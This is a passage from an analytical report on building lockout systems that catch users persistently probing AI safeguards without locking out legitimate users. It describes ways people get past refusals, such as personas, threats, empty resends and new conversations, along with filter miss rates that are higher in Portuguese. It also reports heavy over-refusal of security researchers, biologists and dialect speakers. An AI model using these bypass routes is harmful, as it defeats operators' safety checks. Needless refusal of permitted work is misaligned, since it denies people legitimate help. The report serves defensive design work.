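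The public evidence doesn't show whether log4j's work on the television caused the ban. Tom's Hardware reports that log4j used OpenAI's tools to hack the television, but log4j's post about the ban didn't mention the television, and by 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed which activity it had flagged. It is therefore also unclear whether OpenAI made a mistake, and whether it based the decision on one request or a long series.

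OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni did comment on such restrictions more generally. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, he wrote on X that users should not lose their accounts simply for reverse-engineering devices. He described the blocks as largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing the problem. His comments are good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, but they don't establish what happened to log4j.

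Security researchers are especially likely to look like attackers because ordinary models refuse so much of what they ask. CafeF cites an internal OpenAI test of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, completed 95%. If most of the failures were refusals, a researcher using the standard model could send 20 requests for authorised work and receive 20 refusals, and a system that only counts refusals would classify the researcher as a persistent attacker.

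OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program reduces refusals for verified defenders, including those who analyse malware or reverse-engineer software. It's not known whether log4j had applied. The day after the ban, another user asked OpenAI to clarify whether people need special approval to analyse and take control of their own devices, or whether standard access is enough. Without a clear answer, researchers may not know they need to apply until they lose their accounts.

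Users report widely different experiences with appeals. One reported receiving a standard rejection letter within an hour. Another claimed that, after several appeals, OpenAI restored their account in about 20 minutes. Nobody has verified either story, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on similar bans, so these cases can't show how often appeals succeed.

In another unverified complaint, the forum thread *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a user suspects that OpenAI's filter misread the instructions for a moderation bot. The bot was supposed to delete sexual content involving children, so its instructions named the material that the filter looks for. If a bot like this resends its instructions with every message it checks, one misreading could look like hundreds of violations. The user also wrote that the suspension email mentioned an earlier warning that never arrived.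 If that's true, the user had no chance to correct the problem before the suspension.

Business customers report similar problems. In May 2026, a developer at a startup ran a small batch of requests on Azure and then could no longer deploy any model. Le (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry*, describes waiting several days, thinking the block was temporary. A Microsoft moderator replied that the abuse detection system had blocked the whole resource and that only an appeal could lift the block. The appeal had to include the subscription details, the resource's name and an explanation of how the developer was using it.

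The moderator listed repeated requests and frequent calls among the patterns that can trigger such a block, but did not say which had triggered this one. Both are normal in batch work. A program that summarises 500 customer reviews sends the same instructions with each review, so its prompts would look like near-duplicates unless the detector removed the shared text first.

Legitimate users who keep running into restrictions may move to models that no provider monitors. Matt Brown, principal consultant at the security firm Brown Fine Security, described restrictions similar to those other researchers had faced. He suggested that the restrictions were pushing him to invest in his own hardware and alternative models. Brown has already used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download and run, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in his propane tank's gas monitor.

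## Catching persistent probing without disrupting legitimate users

Other legitimate users besides security researchers can have histories that look like probing. Many people send several versions of one request for reasons unrelated to safeguards, and a lockout system has to tell them apart from attackers.

### Who repeats prompts innocently

Legitimate users probably send similar prompts most often because the first answer was bad. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people reported on their own conversations with chatbots. Users sent at least one follow-up prompt in 61.5% of all conversations and in 80% of those about coding and debugging. They reported a failure in 30% of the conversations with follow-ups, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. A run of similar questions to a programming tutor may only mean that its explanations aren't helping.

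Writers produce much longer runs. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, found 275,635 story requests in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Corll also used. They linked two requests if the word trigrams in their first 300 tokens had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5, a test very close to Corll's for repeated messages. This produced 24,291 groups of edited versions, in which users had, for example, changed a character's name or moved the plot to another city. At least half the groups contained three prompts or fewer, but the largest contained 1,811.

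For 94.2% of the edited prompts, the closest earlier version was in a different conversation. A system that groups prompts by account would therefore find long series of near-duplicates from people writing fiction. One that groups them by conversation would find very few, but would miss attackers who open a new chat for each attempt.

Developers send many similar prompts when they test a prompt template, the fixed instructions that an app puts around each user's message. They change one sentence and run the same 50 examples again. A separate API key for testing would keep these runs out of the app's normal history.

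Automatic retries can also turn one refusal into several. Suppose an agent (a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps) resends each failed request four times. A single request from the user then leaves five identical refused prompts in the history, enough to start a cooldown under the tutor's policy. The operator can avoid this by counting one refusal per task, or by returning an error code that stops the software from retrying.

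Safety researchers repeat prompts because their measurements require it. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 questions about protein design to each of 19 models five times. The share of strict refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. The team would have collected about 670 refusals from the model with the highest rate, many for identical prompts.

### What users do after a refusal

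Public chat logs give some idea of how people react to a refusal. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, that had at least a slight risk score from an OpenAI moderation tool. A language model classified 3,046 messages that users sent immediately after a refusal. Of those that contained any text, 58% retried or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics such as giving the chatbot a persona or threatening it. After prompts that the chatbot had answered, 6.5% of follow-ups used such tactics.

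These percentages exclude users who gave up after a refusal. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, so the users who remained were probably more persistent than average. The classification also covers only what a message does, not whether the refused request was legitimate. A system that treated every retry as probing would flag 78% of these follow-ups. One that counted only jailbreak-style tactics would flag 20% but miss attackers who reword politely.

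In the WildChat data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages users sent after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model answer again, and in a spot check the model often produced the content it had just refused. A similarity check has no text to compare in an empty message, so the operator would need to treat an empty message after a refusal as a repeat of the refused request.

Honest users also learn that resending a refused prompt can work. Deshmukh and colleagues found that, among sensitive story prompts, 17% of those sent after a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. The average user's resends avoided refusal about 36% of the time. Among people who tried both, resending worked 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the same one. Opening a new conversation after a refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone is trying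 to avoid detection.

The wording of the service's refusals can add to the repetition. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated the same refusal word for word, users escalated or stopped interacting. The paper recommends following a refusal with a constructive next step. If the tutor offers a hint with each refusal, fewer confused students should have reason to reword the question.

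### Counting repetition only after refusals

The main way to protect legitimate users is to ignore repeated prompts unless the model has also refused them or a filter has flagged them, as the tutor's scoring rule does. This works for most people because refusals are rare in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) estimated that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat.

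The protection depends on what the person writes about. Deshmukh and colleagues found that models refused 1.9% of ordinary story prompts but about 23% of explicit ones, which covered sexual, fetish and body-humour content. The table shows how likely someone is to receive at least three refusals across ten versions of a prompt, assuming each version has the same independent chance of refusal.

| Chance of refusal per prompt | Chance of at least three refusals in ten |
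|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.9% (ordinary stories) | 0.07% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 23% (explicit stories) | 41% |

On a service that allows explicit fiction, the remedy would do little for the people who write it.

The table also shows that a lockout that counts refusals can greatly enlarge a filter's bias. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 1% of prompts in standard English and 5% of prompts in a regional dialect. Dialect speakers receive five times as many wrong refusals, but they are about 100 times as likely to receive three wrong refusals in ten prompts.

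Some safety filters are biased against particular dialects. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested image generators' filters on five English dialects and found that one filter's rate of wrongly blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English. It traced much of the problem to training data dominated by standard English, and balancing the dialects in training largely corrected it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even when the text didn't mention race.

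Filters can also be biased against certain topics. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with a list of banned words and found weak to moderate agreement. Such lists are known to suppress sex education and harmless mentions of identity. The agreement is a reason to check whether the classifiers make the same mistakes, though it doesn't prove that they do.

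Lockouts based on refusal counts may affect biologists most. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, which they interpret as a sign that the models use a small set of standard refusals instead of reasoning case by case. When they varied the general instructions given to two of these models, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. A biologist who rewords a legitimate question may therefore keep being refused. Some of the refusals in the test were appropriate, however, since a third of the questions concerned toxins or especially dangerous pathogens.

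Refusals are hard to count accurately. Kireyev used two automated judges to identify them, and the judges agreed on 89% of the models' first replies. In one set of GPT-4o-mini conversations, the second judge classified as answers 82% of the replies that the first had labeled refusals, probably because that model often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. A tracking system should use the filter's log where it can, instead of guessing from the reply whether a request was refused.

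An operator can recheck refused prompts with a second filter before adding them to the score, so that fewer mistaken refusals count against legitimate users. This helps only if the two filters make different mistakes, and filters trained on the same data may well refuse the same legitimate questions from a biologist.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an unbiased detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Corll's formula had 90.8% recall and a 1.20% false positive rate per conversation on test data in which more than one conversation in 20 was an attack. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack on a real service and the detector performed equally well, it would raise about 13 false alarms for every attack it caught.

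Out of a million conversations, 1,000 are attacks, and the detector flags 908 of them. It also flags 1.2% of the other 999,000, which is 11,988 legitimate conversations. Precision is therefore 908 out of 12,896, or 7%. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flagged conversations would take more than 1,000 hours.

With recall r, false positive rate f and a share a of conversations that are attacks,

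precision = r × a / (r × a + f × (1 - a)).

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 18 (Corll's test data) | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

Waiting for a second flag would greatly improve precision if flags were independent. Suppose every user has two conversations, one user in 1,000 is an attacker in both, and the system acts only if the detector flags both. The chance of catching an attacker then falls from 90.8% to 82% (0.908²), while the false positive rate falls from 1.2% to 0.0144%. Precision, now counted per user, rises to 85%.

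### Why false flags fall on the same people

False flags for the same user are unlikely to be independent. Some of Corll's false flags came from role play, and someone who enjoys one role play will probably start another soon, using many of the same phrases.

Suppose 5% of legitimate users have habits that trigger the detector in 20% of their conversations, while the rest trigger it in 0.21%. The average is still 1.2%, but the chance that a random legitimate user triggers it in both of two conversations is 0.2%, about 14 times as high as it would be if flags were independent. The precision of the two-flag rule therefore falls from 85% to 29%.

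The difference grows with the number of flags required. The next table gives the share of legitimate users who would reach the limit in 50 conversations.

| Flags required | Every user has the same 1.2% rate | 5% of users cause most false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 14% |
| 2 | 12% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.9% |

When false flags are concentrated among a few users, fewer people get one, but the 5% who receive most of them get about ten each. Raising the limit from two to five barely helps these users, and it gives attackers more attempts. An operator gains more by finding what these users have in common and correcting the detector.

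How strongly errors cluster on a real service is unknown, but Kireyev found that one user's conversations can be closely related. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo data, the margin of error became 6.55 times as wide when the analysis stopped treating each user's conversations as independent. A log with 1/43 as many independent conversations would have given the same margin. This result is about how people react to refusals rather than how often a detector flags them. The margin hardly changed in similar data for GPT-4o, where most conversations came from people who appeared only once.

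### Maiorano's tutoring benchmark

Maiorano's benchmark of 369 attacks and 111 legitimate student queries is the published test closest to the tutor's situation. It compares Maiorano's own filters with Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which used GPT-4.1 to judge each prompt in this test.

| Filter and setting | Attacks missed | Legitimate queries blocked |
|---|---|---|
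| Maiorano's filters | 46.34% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, default | 38.48% | 3.60% |
| Prompt Guard, higher threshold | 40.65% | 0% |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.22% |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.44% | 0% |

In Maiorano's main comparison, the paper's filters missed almost half of the attacks but had no false positives, while NeMo caught every attack but blocked about one legitimate query in six. However, NeMo's permissive setting also had no false positives and missed only nine attacks. The main advantages of Maiorano's filters are speed and cost. They took 2.5 milliseconds per query, while NeMo took about 1.7 seconds in its permissive setting and cost $12.50 per 1,000 queries in the main comparison.

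A missed attack did not necessarily give the student a solution. Maiorano sent the 171 missed attacks to a tutor based on GPT-4.1. The provider's content filter rejected 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automated search found no leaked code, though it may have missed subtler help.

The filters missed 25.1% of attacks in English and 73.5% of attacks in Portuguese. A lockout based on how many prompts these filters block would act much later, if at all, against someone probing in Portuguese than in English.

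Maiorano's design also includes a session layer that reacts to consecutive blocks and rapid queries. In the benchmark it blocked nothing, because every test query stood alone. The benchmark therefore did not measure how well the layer would catch persistent students or how often it would interrupt honest ones.

Zero false positives in 111 queries is also weak evidence. If the true false positive rate is q, the chance of seeing none is

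(1 - q)^111.

This equals 5% when q is about 2.7%, so the test can't rule out a rate of that size with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of queries gives nearly the same answer. At 2.7%, a student who sends 200 legitimate prompts in a term would get about five wrong refusals. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Maiorano would need about 3,000 legitimate queries with no false positives. Even then, the result would apply only to queries like those in the test, which a language model helped to write.

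NeMo's 18 false positives were spread unevenly across user types. In its balanced setting, it blocked six of 21 legitimate queries written for a "curious beginner" and one of 22 written for a "red team tester", someone who deliberately tries to break the system. These numbers are too small to prove a pattern, but a filter that mostly blocks beginners would be a poor basis for locking students out.

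### How to test a lockout system

Testing a detector requires complete account histories from real users, because single prompts contain no repetition. An operator can start by running the detector silently, so that it records when it would have warned or blocked someone but takes no action. The log then also shows what attackers do next when they aren't interrupted. A live trial has to follow, because people behave differently after a warning.

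The test data should be newer than the training data. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 legitimate prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the detector weekly on its own labels cut the average share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1% per prompt. The dataset contains only single prompts, so it doesn't show whether patterns of repeated attempts change as quickly.

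Legitimate histories should match the attacks in length and topic. Otherwise, the detector can score well just by counting turns, as Mishra and colleagues found. The legitimate group should also include enough people who repeat themselves innocently, such as writers, developers and biologists, because a random sample may contain too few of them.

Error rates should be counted per user. If 1,000 false flags all belong to ten people, the rate per conversation may be very low even though those ten people can't use the service. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one legitimate user in 1,000 is wrongly locked out, a test needs about 3,000 legitimate users and no wrongful lockouts. More prompts from the same 100 people would not make up for having too few users.

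For each attacker, the test should record the number of attempts, the time elapsed and whether any attempt succeeded before the system intervened. A detector that locks an account after the 30th attempt has the same recall as one that locks it after the fifth. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding within 30 attempts and a 5% chance within five.

The time legitimate users lose to wrongful lockouts matters more to them than the number of lockouts. Two hundred 15-minute cooldowns block people for 50 hours in total, while one lockout from Friday evening to Monday evening lasts 72 hours. The operator should report both the total time lost and the longest individual lockouts, since the average can be low even when one person is locked out for three days.

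Appeals reveal some wrongful lockouts but not the total number. Suppose 100 people are locked out, 20 appeal and 15 win. At least 15 of the lockouts were wrong, but the 80 people who didn't appeal may have given up, opened new accounts or been locked out correctly. Reviewing a random sample of all lockouts would give a better estimate of precision.

Missed attacks are harder to find by sampling. In the earlier example with one attack per 1,000 conversations, the detector misses 92 attacks in a million conversations, so a reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would expect to find only about one. The operator therefore also needs testers to attempt a known number of attacks from ordinary-looking accounts.

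### Setting the threshold by cost

No detector removes the choice between missing attackers and locking out honest users. Let p be the probability that a user is an attacker, given the evidence so far. Let M be the harm from a missed attack, W the harm from a wrongful lockout, and s the share of attackers whom a lockout would really stop. Locking the account does more good than harm on average if

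p × s × M > (1 - p) × W,

which is the same as

p > W / (W + s × M).

For the homework tutor, a missed attack gives a student one finished solution. A wrongful lockout can leave another student without help the night before a deadline, so the operator might consider it five times as bad. If every lockout stops the attacker, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%.

For a service guarding dangerous biological information, a missed attack might be 100 times as harmful as a wrongful lockout. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1%. The table applies both thresholds to a detector with 90.8% recall and a 1.20% false positive rate, using assumed attack rates for each service.

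| | Homework tutor | Biology service |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that are attacks | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability of an attack after one flag | 80% | 7% |
| Probability needed for a lockout | 83% | 1% |
| Response to one flag | Warning | Lockout and urgent review |

The tutor waits even though its flag is usually right. The biology service locks out the users it flags even though about 13 of every 14 would be innocent, so it needs reviewers who can restore access within hours. Faster reviews also reduce W, which makes early lockouts easier to justify.

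Milder responses need less evidence. If a warning from the tutor does a tenth as much harm as a leaked solution and persuades half of the students who receive it to stop, the threshold for a warning is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. If half of the tutor's attackers could log in with another account, however, the threshold for a lockout would rise from 83% to 91%, because the lockout would stop fewer attackers but harm honest students just as much.

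The same reasoning applies to the per-prompt filter. Suppose one prompt in 100 is an attack and NeMo performs as it did in Maiorano's test. In 1,000 prompts, switching from the permissive to the balanced setting would stop an extra 0.24 attacks and wrongly block about 161 legitimate prompts. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than about 660 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. That ratio could be reasonable for instructions that make a virus more transmissible, but it would be hard to justify for a homework solution.

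These harm estimates are all rough judgements, and for the most dangerous information the formula isn't useful for setting a lockout. If a missed attack is more than 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful lockout, and one new user in 1,000 is an attacker, the formula leads to blocking everyone before their first prompt. An operator would do better to verify who people are and why they need the information before giving them access.
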